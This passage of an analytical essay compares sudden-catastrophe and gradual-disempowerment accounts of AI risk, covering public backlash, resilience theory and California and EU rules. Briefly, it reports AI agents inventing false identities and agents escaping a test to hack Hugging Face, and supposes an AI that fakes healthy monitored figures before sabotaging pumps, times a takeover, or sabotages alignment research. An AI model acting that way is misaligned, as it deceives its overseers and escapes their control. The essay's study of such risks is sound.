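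People have organised against technologies that threatened them before. The Luddites broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička sees the beginnings of something similar in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and the Hollywood writers' fight for rules on AI. People who feel they are losing a freedom often try to win it back, a tendency psychologists call *reactance*. Resistance could begin before the most feared systems exist. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which the mere expectation of such systems changes society enough to redirect AI's development, which could help prevent the predicted disaster.

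The claim that only reinforcing feedback appears is too strong. Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative path as a zigzag with partial recoveries and writes that society's capacity for self-correction diminishes, which implies it had some to begin with. She also describes citizens resisting surveillance, although governments respond with more of it. The criticism is fair for the 2040 scenario, however, because nobody in it wins a strike or gets a product banned, and people take to the streets only after the power goes out.

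Still, more conflict would not necessarily reduce the risk. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence to it. A struggle between them could destroy trust faster than chatbots would, or could itself trigger the catastrophe. Jedlička accepts that a government might crush such a revolt and entrench the existing order for decades, and that a slow decline could last a long time before any revolt.

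Resistance to automation has also rarely had lasting success. In reply to another critic, Cappelen and colleagues could not think of a good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban. It has tended to cause delays instead. Their closest example was New Jersey, where a law inspired partly by worries about automation still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Unrest in one country has little influence on AI policy in another.

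### The public reaction of autumn 2026

Kasirzadeh compares society to the frog in the fable that stays in slowly heating water until it boils. Unlike the frog, American voters resisted in the autumn of 2026. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77% of voters rejected data centre development. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so many of the votes took place where opponents had already organised, and the 77% figure is weak evidence of national opinion.

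Schools had acted earlier. In September, New York City banned generative AI for elementary and middle school pupils, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students, Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). In AP-NORC's October poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly.

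People notice gradual change and react long before anything collapses. The accumulative hypothesis can still hold if they react to the wrong things. Mahoney traces the data centre votes to anger over utility bills, water use and air pollution. Data centres featured in many Texas campaigns, and *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes resentment there of a tax break projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. These are real grievances, and several are distributional harms, but none is among the five in Kasirzadeh's scenario. A town that keeps out a data centre can still use AI that runs elsewhere, and its residents remain just as exposed to manipulation, surveillance and job losses. If enough towns refused, computing might become scarcer and AI might spread more slowly, giving people more time to deal with the other harms, but developers might also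 simply build elsewhere.

A data centre is unusually easy to oppose. Everyone can see the building, the electricity bill arrives every month, and construction can't start until local officials approve it. Li and colleagues give three reasons why slow harms are harder to oppose: no striking event draws attention to them, their causes are hard to separate, and researchers have trouble measuring them. Residents of the irrigated region would probably vote down a pumping station that doubled their water bills, but they would never get a vote on whether the last trained operator should retire.

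The school bans count more heavily against Kasirzadeh. If children fail to learn to write and reason because software does it for them, the damage may take years to show, and officials acted without waiting for it. But their authority does not extend to what pupils do at home, and no comparable authority stops adults from letting their skills fade at work. The reactions of 2026 make a smooth, unopposed slide into collapse hard to believe, but they are much weaker evidence that people will catch losses that don't cost them money.

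### What happened with social media

Social media is a useful test of how slow harms develop because it is a personalised technology already in daily use on an enormous scale. Li and colleagues draw on it for their *Trajectory Neglect Thesis*, which holds that safety work that concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents underestimates harms that depend on a history of use. For example, an assistant might repeatedly tell a lonely user that a quarrel proves other people cannot be trusted. Each reply could pass a safety check even though together they make the user more isolated.

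They use "accumulative" more broadly than Kasirzadeh does, because their sense requires neither a trigger nor a collapse. They do not claim such harms are as severe as existential threats, and they argue from existing research and report no new experiment.

The research supports parts of the analogy. In one study Li and colleagues cite, people who received approval for expressing moral outrage online became more likely to express it later. This is the kind of reinforcing feedback the accumulative hypothesis depends on, although the study measured what people wrote, not how angry they were. Other research found that people with similar views cluster together online, though this does not mean every cluster radicalises its members.

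Evidence of overall harm is much less clear. In a study of adolescents, social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. Results for chatbots are similarly mixed. A four-week randomised trial assigned participants different types of chatbot and conversation and found no significant effects from these differences. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but loneliness or distress may have led them to use it more. Another study found that three weeks with a flattering AI affected people's satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. Research on AI companions found that they temporarily relieved loneliness.

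Both sides can find support in such results. If a fifth of users lose 5 points on a well-being scale and the rest gain 1.25, the average change is zero, and a study that reports only the average will miss a serious harm. But a researcher who searches for harmed groups will find some by chance. At the usual 5% significance level, testing twenty groups with no real effect produces one false alarm on average.

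The social media record therefore partly fits the accumulative hypothesis. It supports the claims that repeated use can reinforce itself and that the effects are hard to establish, but it gives no example of such effects combining to collapse a society. The absence of a collapse is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a system like Vredenburgh's banks can look sound until shortly before it fails.

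The same research gives a reason to doubt that noticing a slow harm is enough to correct it. Li and colleagues cite a study finding that exposure to opposing views on social media could worsen political polarisation, even though such exposure is an obvious remedy for narrow online circles.

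## Gradual disempowerment, where the two framings meet

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a collapse that nobody could overlook. Kulveit and colleagues describe a decline that could pass for prosperity the whole way down. Like the researchers who expect a sudden takeover, they fear an existential catastrophe, but the process they have in mind is closer to the slow erosion that worries sustainability researchers. *Gradual disempowerment* is the incremental loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. No AI system has to seek power or deceive anyone for it to happen. The argument consists of six claims:

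1. Economies, governments and other large social systems serve human interests reasonably well.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems run on human labour and thought.
3. Systems that rely on AI instead will serve people less well.
4. AI will win many key roles partly because it pursues the goals it is given more ruthlessly than people do, which pulls the systems further from human interests.
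5. When one system drifts away from human interests, others become more likely to follow.
6. People could therefore lose their influence, perhaps for good, and in the extreme case die out.

The opening claim is only that population, wealth and life expectancy have grown because social systems, despite wars, pollution and injustice, help people more than they harm them. Some critics think even this is too generous. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002, and concluded that majorities generally lose when they disagree with economic elites. If that is right, many people have less influence to lose than the argument assumes, and fewer ways to defend it.

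### Why institutions need people

In the irrigated region, the water authority once had to keep its pump operators reasonably content, whether or not it cared about them, because a strike in July would have killed the crop. When software runs the pumps, a strike no longer threatens the crop, and the operators have to rely on votes, complaints and the goodwill of their former employer. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same thing to happen across whole societies.

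People have leverage in the economy as workers and customers. Most households live on wages, and firms make what households buy. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages fall, and ordinary people have less influence over what firms produce. In its profile of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes how this could begin without anyone feeling a loss. A financial firm whose AI outperforms human traders makes money, so its competitors adopt AI too. Later, a company's board tries to change direction against its AI's advice, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. The board can still legally overrule the AI, but doing so loses shareholders a lot of money.

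Culture has had a different safeguard. Until now, people have had to make and pass on every song, sermon and slogan, so ideas that ruined their followers tended to die out. AI systems can write, perform and keep people company without needing food or raising children. With their help, a movement that left its members isolated and destitute could still keep producing appealing material. This removes a limit on harmful ideas, though such ideas won't necessarily prevail.

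States need people as taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police. A government is in trouble if people stop paying taxes or if soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, which gives citizens some power even where elections are unfair. Kulveit and colleagues draw an analogy with *rentier states*, which live mainly on income from oil or other natural resources. Such a government can pay its army and buy off opponents without taxing its people's work, and it often gives citizens little say. Revenue from AI could have the same effect. Unlike oil, AI could also replace the soldiers and officials.

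The rentier analogy has limits. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Political scientists still disagree about how far oil, rather than a country's earlier history, explains authoritarian rule. The strength of a country's institutions when AI takes over the work may therefore matter a great deal. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, responds to the worry about disempowerment by pointing out that people will still be able to vote and to regulate AI. This protects people as long as governments honour the results, but the analogy gives us reason to doubt that they always will once they no longer need voters for anything else.

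### How the drift spreads

People who lose influence in one system can try to defend themselves through another. Unemployed workers could vote for laws that protect human work, or boycott firms with no human staff. Kulveit and colleagues expect these defences to weaken together. Firms that profit from replacing people have a reason to lobby against protective laws and to promote the view that such laws are backward, and each replacement leaves them with more money for both. A government that depends on those firms for revenue will hesitate to restrain them, and voters who get their news, entertainment and companionship from AI may not want it to restrain them.

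The result could be relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but stay comfortable, or absolute disempowerment, in which they also lose the means to live well or to live at all. In the irrigated region, for example, automated industries might outbid the residents for water and leave them unable to afford food.

Economic growth makes the absolute version harder to explain. If keeping everyone at today's standard of living took all of today's output, it would take a tenth of the output of an economy ten times as large, and 1% of the output of one a hundred times as large. People would become destitute in such an economy only if nobody who controlled the output would spare that much, or if land, water and energy became so scarce that staying alive cost far more than it does now.

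Some people would not regard the relative version as a disaster. In a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett suggested that peaceful disempowerment could be good, as the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution was. 80,000 Hours also allows that people might flourish under benevolent AI, or one day choose to leave the future to AI systems they consider worthy successors. It worries that people will instead hand over control by accident, in a way few of them would endorse. Barnett's comparison is weaker than it looks, because the aristocrats lost power to other people. If people lost power to systems with no conscious experience, there might be nobody to enjoy what those systems built.

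### Earlier versions in AI safety

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published a similar scenario in 2019. *What failure looks like* tells a story in two parts and rejects the stereotype of a malicious system that takes its creators by surprise. In the first part, "going out with a whimper", machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, which leads to a slow catastrophe because what they can measure is not what they want. A water authority might, for example, reduce complaints by making them harder to file. In the second part, "going out with a bang", training produces patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, come to dominate a system and cause a sudden breakdown. Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano as arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely, which overlooks the second part of his story.

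Two years later, Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* told several stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction without any single person, company or AI system being the cause. In one of them, automated companies trade with each other until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. A *robust agent-agnostic process* is one that continues in much the same way no matter who carries out its parts. Competition between firms is an example. If one manager refuses to automate, a rival takes the business, and the economy ends up roughly where it would have been anyway.

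Christiano doubted that this could happen if the companies' AI was aligned. He argued that a firm whose AI serves its shareholders can automate completely, trade in the same web and produce as efficiently as its rivals, while its profits still belong to people. He asked at what point such a firm would use its resources against its shareholders' interests, and much of the later dispute about gradual disempowerment is over the answer.

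### When the bad state is the resilient one

An ecologist would recognise much of gradual disempowerment. It happens through small steps, each reasonable to whoever takes it, in systems that affect one another. Nobody has to intend the outcome. People who worry about sudden catastrophe would recognise that outcome, because Cappelen and colleagues already count a complete loss of autonomy as a failure to survive.

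The two traditions differ on resilience. Sustainability researchers usually want to protect it, but a bad state can be as resilient as a good one. If the irrigated region, now run entirely by AI, stored grain, planted several varieties and kept backups of its software, it would survive the drought that would have ruined it before. It would also survive strikes, boycotts and a change of government, because none of them would interrupt the water supply.

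The earlier threshold equation can illustrate this if x stands for people's influence over their institutions. When background conditions worsen from a = 0 to a = −0.3, the good state becomes easier to lose, and the push needed to return to it from the bad state rises from 1.0 to about 1.5.

A bad state is locked in when it withstands people's efforts to leave it. In Kasirzadeh's account, a society collapses when it is too weak to absorb a shock. A locked-in society may absorb every shock, including those that people cause deliberately to regain control, so work that prevents collapse can entrench disempowerment. For example, backup generators make a blackout less dangerous, but they also make a data centre harder to switch off. Other measures help with both problems. Operators who can run the pumps by hand are useful in a drought, which gives the authority a reason to keep listening to them.

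In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, Christiano explained why such a state might last. Once people have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI "employees", they have no other way of getting it done. The system could also stop them from reversing the change, and almost all the actors in the world, by then mostly AIs, would not want it reversed. Dependence could arise even if the AIs were perfectly obedient, but the rest of the explanation assumes that they have their own wishes and act on them, which brings it close to the takeover argument.

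A trend towards dependence is therefore not enough to establish lock-in. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways civilisation could fail, similarly argues that the concentration of power is not in itself permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss also has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail.

### Davidson's objections

Tom Davidson, who has studied how AI could help a tiny group seize power, thinks the argument mostly fails to do this. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, begins with ownership. If wages disappear, the income goes to whoever owns the companies, machines and land. By default those owners are people, and they can have highly capable AI invest for them. AI systems might earn wages too, but they are easy to copy, so competition could push their pay down to the cost of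 their computing power and leave them nothing to save. If they earned more, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the revenue to people.

Davidson expects people with money to keep their influence over culture too. AI may produce most of what people watch and read, but it will compete for human customers. People it harms will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who flourish. He doesn't consider this argument conclusive, and he agrees that culture becomes more dangerous once it no longer has to keep people productive.

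Davidson also accepts that most people could lose badly. Only a small fraction of humanity would own enough capital to matter, and a state that doesn't need its citizens' work has less reason to look after them. But this would concentrate power in a few people rather than take it from everyone. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose control unless their AI was misaligned. There are only dozens of them, they deal with each other repeatedly, and truthful AI advisers could warn them where events were heading. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

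Davidson does not think handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned system might get them more of what they want than deciding for themselves would. The region's residents might receive a fairer share of the water from such a system than they did from officials. Refusing to hand over control could then be a grave mistake.

Davidson would also postpone much of the work on gradual disempowerment. It may be too late to stop an AI takeover or a coup once it is apparent, so people have to prepare in advance. In a slow decline, they have time to see what is going wrong and better AI to help them fix it.

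Davidson's last objection is that the most distinctive version of the scenario needs AI systems that are misaligned enough to neglect people's interests but not enough to seize power. He doubts that systems would stay that way for years while millions of AIs worked on fixing misalignment. If the AIs doing this research were fairly well aligned, they would make their successors more so. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI.

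### The authors' replies

Replying in the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit asked what the AI would be aligned to. He thinks disempowerment can happen even if AI does what its developers want and approve of. AI systems in a government would serve the government as an institution, and the people nominally in charge would end up approving whatever it produced. If the systems served the president personally instead, the country would be changing from a republic into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist.

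His example of formal power without real power is the British monarchy. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects taxes in the King's name, though the King has hardly any say in how the money is raised or spent. Another participant objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was driven out, and later monarchs gave up the rest knowing what had happened to them. The equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries and peaceful surrender in others, which is much closer to the sudden-catastrophe framing.

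Kulveit argued that investments and public payments are only as safe as the state that protects them, so people without wages depend on the state more. Davidson answered that property already depends on the state completely. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf said that a worker who loses all their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. This is a good reply because the ability to earn limits the damage that a government or a thief can do, and AI would take that ability away.

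However, it does not show that AI would end up with the money. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that AI is likely to favour very large pools of capital, and that investors may get the best returns by delegating decisions to a few human or AI agents. Millions of small shareholders could receive dividends without making any decisions. If the agents are human, this is the concentration of power that Davidson predicts. If they are AI, the outcome depends on whether the owners could still dismiss them.

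Kulveit also thinks that Davidson overestimates money's influence on culture, because culture shapes what customers want. He points to anonymous social media accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, who have little money but influence political debate among far richer Americans. Davidson replies that people would still own the AI that makes the culture. Ownership may not help much if the owners are shareholders in companies that compete for attention, since a company can please its shareholders by making its product harder to stop using.

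Kulveit (2025) argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that personal AI would not solve the problem either. Even if everyone had a representative aligned to them, states and corporations would have AI as well. A million representatives with different goals would struggle to coordinate, so individuals could lose influence to institutions even as their own tools improved. Kulveit's best guess is that people also need something like a state aligned with empowering its citizens. But the state is one of the systems he expects to drift, so this remedy has to be in place before the drift has gone far.

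One of the original paper's co-authors argued that even the most powerful people might knowingly give up control. A leader could accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards, and leaders who refused such bargains might lose out to those who accepted. Davidson replied that this still involves misalignment, because otherwise the leader could hand control to an AI that would keep representing the leader's interests.

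The disagreement depends partly on whether the losses from caution happen once or recur every year. Suppose two groups are equally rich, and one insists on keeping people in control. If this costs the careful group 10% of its wealth once, and both groups then grow at the same rate, it permanently holds about 47% of their combined wealth. If caution instead slows its growth to 8% a year while the other group grows at 10%, its share falls to 37% after thirty years and 14% after a hundred. A lasting solution to alignment would be more like the one-time loss, and having people check every important decision would be more like the slower growth.

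Davidson also asked why the economy, culture and the state, which start out good, wouldn't keep one another that way if they reinforce one another. One possible answer comes from Lake Veluwe, where feedback kept the water clear only until phosphorus had built up. In gradual disempowerment, the slow variable corresponding to phosphorus would be how much institutions need people. This makes the argument coherent, but nobody has shown that the feedback is strong enough to create a threshold.

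### Whether people would respond in time

Some researchers on existential risk argue that people may be unable to deal with a slow problem as it appears, because a threat can damage their capacity to respond to it. They call this process a *disempowerment spiral*. For example, a criminal gang that is taking over a city intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police, so each success makes the next one easier. To respond to a threat, people have to understand what is happening, act on it and cooperate, and AI could weaken all of these abilities. Citizens might rely on AI to tell them what is happening, for instance, and officials might no longer understand the systems they are supposed to regulate.

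The point of no return in such a spiral usually comes well before the victim is helpless, and it can be hard to recognise. A government may discover that it can no longer shut down an automated service only when it tries. The proposed metrics of human influence are meant to give earlier warning.

Truthful AI advisers would help, but political leaders already ignore good advice, and an AI designed to satisfy people may withhold bad news they don't want to hear. Good advice also has to reach enough people. If half the countries in an AI race let their systems negotiate a treaty and the other half refuse, the race continues.

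The spiral argument shows that a slow problem isn't necessarily correctable, but people can still correct one early in a spiral, and they may correct this one. That is a reason to take cheap precautions now, such as keeping some trained operators, even if Davidson is right that most of the research can wait.

### Which premises survive

Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument himself. In his version, about twenty frontier companies supply hundreds of others with AI that doesn't seek power but isn't fully aligned. People increasingly prefer systems that flatter them, and treat warnings as attacks on their way of life. To compete at all, people have to use superintelligent systems that divert more than 99% of the value they create to their own ends. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected and called it a coherent threat, though he still considers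 it much less worrying than AI that seeks power.

Davidson and his critics agree that institutions will need people less as AI takes over their work. If AI becomes able to replace most human labour, most people would therefore lose bargaining power. Jedlička points out that gradual scenarios assume AI will progress to that point without interruption. The systems may reinforce one another's drift, but the links between them could also help people defend themselves.

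Concluding that all people would be disempowered, rather than most, requires a further premise. AI might be misaligned in the mild way Davidson describes, the people who head institutions might lose control of them, or staying in control might require a permanent sacrifice. Any of these could be true, but the published exchange does not establish that one of them is.

Permanent rule by a few dozen people would still be lock-in, and for everyone else it might feel much the same as rule by machines. But the remedies differ, because AI that faithfully obeys its owners would help a small group keep everyone else out of power, while it might also prevent humans from losing control of institutions altogether.

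## What each framing misses

The two framings concentrate on different parts of one problem. The earlier calculation about Kasirzadeh's hypothesis separates those parts. In any one year,

chance of catastrophe = chance of a shock × chance that the shock causes collapse

If a shock has a 2% chance of happening each year and a 10% chance of causing collapse when it does, the chance of catastrophe is 0.2% a year, or about 18% over a century. Halving either chance halves the yearly risk. AI safety researchers mostly try to make shocks less likely, for instance by testing models before release or training them not to deceive people. Resilience researchers mostly try to reduce the chance that a shock causes collapse, and want societies to keep spare capacity and several ways of doing essential jobs.

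According to *Global systemic risk*, a page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, research on global catastrophes has made only limited connections to systemic risk, and research on systemic risk rarely considers worst cases. Losses in one area can therefore cancel progress in the other without anyone noticing. If safety researchers halve the annual chance of a shock from 2% to 1%, but growing dependence on software doubles the chance that a shock causes collapse from 10% to 20%, the risk of collapse is still 0.2% a year.

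### Stresses and triggers

*Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar multiplication to explain how crises start. A *stress* is a slow pressure, such as rising inequality, that weakens whatever keeps a system steady. A *trigger* is a fast event, such as the bankruptcy of a large company. A crisis requires both. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had spent years trading opaque securities based on overvalued houses and had tied their balance sheets closely together. The collapse of Lehman Brothers then triggered a cascade of defaults.

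They also describe how a stress in one system can produce the trigger in another, which the simple formula leaves out. Global warming, for example, disrupts habitats and brings people into contact with unfamiliar animals, which makes a virus more likely to jump to humans and start a pandemic. Dependence on AI could work the same way, because a society that runs everything on software is easier to bring down and gives attackers more targets. If dependence doubles both chances, the yearly risk rises fourfold, from 0.2% to 0.8% (4% × 20%).

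A crisis can also deepen the stress that helped cause it, as when a financial crisis leaves governments with more debt. A society that survives one shock may then be less likely to survive the next. Lawrence and colleagues offer these ideas as a way to form hypotheses. They do not quantify the links, and they say researchers still understand little about how one global crisis leads to another.

A collapse is an existential catastrophe only if it is also permanent, so the formula needs a third probability. If one collapse in ten were permanent, the risk in the example would be 0.02% a year. Kasirzadeh's scenario doesn't include what might prevent recovery, but researchers who study global catastrophes have suggested some possibilities. They use the term *latent risk* for a danger that stays dormant until conditions change. People have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easy to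 reach, so the survivors of a collapse might be unable to repeat the industrial revolution. They might also have lost the older techniques that complex systems replaced. Nobody can test these ideas, but they suggest preparations that both framings tend to overlook, such as preserving simple tools and the knowledge of how to use them.

### When the shock can choose its target

The formula works best for storms and accidents. Suppose the irrigated region has ten pumping stations, and a serious fault at any of them has a 10% chance of bringing down the whole network. The authority strengthens nine of them, which cuts the chance there to 1%. If faults strike at random, the average chance that a fault causes a collapse falls from 10% to 1.9%. But an agent that knows the layout and wants to bring down the network will attack the station the authority left alone, where the chance is still 10%.

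An agent can also choose when to cause a shock. Suppose a shock has a 55% chance of causing collapse in a drought year and a 5% chance in any other year. If one year in ten is a drought year, an accident that is equally likely in any year has a 10% chance of causing collapse, but a shock caused by an agent that can wait for a drought has a 55% chance.

But the formula can also understate the value of defence. In the earlier example of a fairly content AI system, the system attempts a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%. Suppose better security lowers that chance from 95% to 85%. The system then stops trying, and the risk from it falls to zero for as long as the security holds. Someone who assumed that attempts would continue at the same rate would expect the risk to fall by only about a tenth.

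When the opponent is intelligent, the chance of an attack depends on how likely it is to succeed at a given place and time. A resilience programme judged by average losses could therefore spend its whole budget without protecting the one station an attacker would target, even though a modest improvement there might prevent the attack altogether.

### What the slow-degradation framing misses

Resilience research was shaped by studies of lakes and fisheries, which do not deceive the people who monitor them. Lawrence and colleagues describe triggers as usually random, unpredictable and local. That description fits a sea urchin disease much better than it fits the agents in the AISI incident, which invented false identities to achieve their goals.

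Early-warning methods have a similar gap. They look for slow recovery from small disturbances, which an AI system waiting for a good opportunity would not show. It can keep the pumps running perfectly until the day it stops them, and if it knows which figures the authority checks, it can keep those figures looking healthy. Detecting it would require examining the system itself, which is AI safety work.

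Another problem is that some damage happens too fast for *adaptive management*, an approach many resilience researchers favour, in which managers try a policy, watch what happens and adjust. At Lake Veluwe there was time for this, because the recovery took almost two decades. Lawrence and colleagues measure slow processes in years and decades and fast ones in days and months, but the agent at the pumps did its damage within a day. A water authority that reviews its policies every spring would not have time to adjust. Lawrence and colleagues recognise a related limit in their own field, where a harmful practice can bring benefits until the system crosses a threshold, and by then it is too late to learn from the mistake.

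Some shocks may also be too large for any society to absorb. In the earlier threshold model, a system in perfect condition survives a sudden shock of up to 1.0, and a badly eroded one survives up to 0.11. A shock of 1.5 destroys both. If the worst AI disasters are that large, the chance that one causes collapse is close to 100% whatever people do about tanks and crop varieties, and only preventing the disaster helps.

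How much this matters depends on how many of the plausible shocks are too large for resilience to make a difference. Takeover by a vastly superior system would be too large, almost by definition. A cyberattack on power grids would not be, and an engineered pandemic might or might not be, depending on vaccines, hospitals and how far people trusted official advice. As long as AI systems depend on human miners and electricians, resilience makes a difference for more of the possible shocks.

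### What the sudden-catastrophe framing misses

Someone who wants only to minimise the chance of existential catastrophe has no reason to care how the region divides its water, unless the division affects that chance. Two policies can be equally safe for humanity even if one of them ruins the smallholders. People who prioritise existential risk may reply that extinction would also be the worst outcome for smallholders, and that working on one problem doesn't mean denying the others. Both points are fair, but choosing between the two policies still requires a view about distributional harm, which an estimate of existential risk does not include.

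Definitions of existential risk can also leave out other species. Kasirzadeh explains in a footnote that she defines existential risk in terms of humanity because most of the literature does, and that this does not lessen the moral significance of non-human sentient beings. She treats Bostrom's definition, which refers to intelligent life that began on Earth, as covering all sentient beings. But the word "intelligent" seems to exclude most animals, as well as forests. A future in which people flourished on a planet with hardly any wild species could count as a complete success under either definition.

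The slow-degradation framing does better here, although many of its supporters value ecosystems mainly for what they do for people. Earth alignment, for example, aims at a stable planet for the benefit of humankind. Neglect of other species is common in AI ethics too, according to a co-author's summary of *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*.

A framing built around events can also miss harm that never becomes an event. Lawrence and colleagues point out that slavery and imperialism caused immense suffering for centuries because they were stable. They define a crisis as sudden, so these do not count as crises. A society locked into a bad but stable state by its dependence on AI would not count either. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis has the same gap because it requires a collapse.

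Finally, lists of catastrophic risks usually consist of hazards, such as asteroids, pandemics and AI, with little about the condition of the society they would strike. In March 2021 a container ship ran aground in the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. The hazard was small, but so many supply chains ran through the canal that the effects spread around the world. Such connections protect against small local failures, since a region with a poor harvest can buy grain from elsewhere, but they also make large failures more likely to spread. An estimate of AI risk that treats society's fragility as fixed will go out of date as these connections multiply, even if the AI systems do not change.

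### The gaps in two sets of rules

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, largely follows the sudden-catastrophe framing. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from "a single incident", according to a California Assembly analysis. The model must also have done something on a short list, which Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) summarises as helping to create or release weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's control.

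If the agent at the pumps were a frontier model and destroyed crops worth more than $1 billion, the case would meet this definition. The drought story would not, because no single incident would have caused the loss, even if 10,000 farms lost $200,000 each over twenty years, for a total of $2 billion. A faulty forecast that ruined every farm on the same day would probably also fall outside the definition, because bad advice is not on the list.

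The definition also misses events that worry people who expect a sudden catastrophe. In 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not consider the hack serious enough to meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under a definition of "critical safety incident" in California's Labor Code, reproduced by FindLaw, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts only if a model uses it against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into somebody else's computers and injures nobody could easily meet neither condition, although the break-in would be the kind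 of warning that safety researchers hope to get.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

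The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers more. Developers can choose to follow it to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models and names four risks that their developers must always assess. It also lists other kinds of harm that they should consider when looking for further risks.

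| Harm | SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Included above the damage threshold | Always assessed |
| Cyberattacks | Included above the threshold, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Always assessed |
| Loss of control | Included above the threshold | Always assessed |
| Harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful people | Not listed | Always assessed |
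| Discrimination, environmental damage, harm to animals, concentration of power | Not listed | To be considered |

The code does not require harm to come from a single incident, and it mentions the environment and non-human welfare. But a developer may consider a slow harm and decide that it is not a systemic risk. Each developer also examines only its own model, so the code shares the weakness that Vredenburgh found in judging each system separately. Ten suppliers of farm software could each truthfully report little danger while a country's farmers lost the ability to farm without such software.

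California deals with some slower harms in other laws. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes several that Newsom signed in September 2026. One was written to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Another prohibits addictive features on certain platforms for users under 16, and a third protects children who use companion chatbots. SB 53's narrow definition is therefore less of an omission than it appears when that law is read alone. A legislature may sensibly write separate laws for bioweapons and unfair dismissal, but someone still has to assess the combined effect of the separate harms.

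### Whether one worry crowds out another

Critics often argue that stories about extinction distract people from the harm AI is doing now. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments, having registered their plans before collecting the data. The 10,800 participants, in the United States and Britain, read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then said how much various risks worried them.

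In the experiments, headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about immediate harms, which had concerned them much more from the start. This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of one danger reduces fear of another.

The online surveys do not test whether institutions have a fixed supply of attention. A foundation can't give the same money to two projects, and a parliamentary committee has limited time. A legislator might remain equally worried about both dangers and still hold every hearing on bioweapons. A few headlines in a survey also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

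The immediate harms in such surveys also differ from slow degradation. A biased hiring program or a fake video harms someone today, and people can picture it. The loss of trained pump operators harms nobody until the drought arrives. Stories about catastrophe might leave concern about bias intact because bias is already familiar. If so, we could learn little from the surveys about how these stories affect concern about dangers that most people have never heard of.

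California's record is weak evidence that laws don't have to crowd each other out either. WilmerHale reports that in the year after the state adopted SB 53, the legislature passed dozens of bills on AI and privacy on the final day of its session, many of them about children, workers and personal data. The evidence is weak because nobody knows what the legislature would have passed without SB 53.

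### Where remedies conflict

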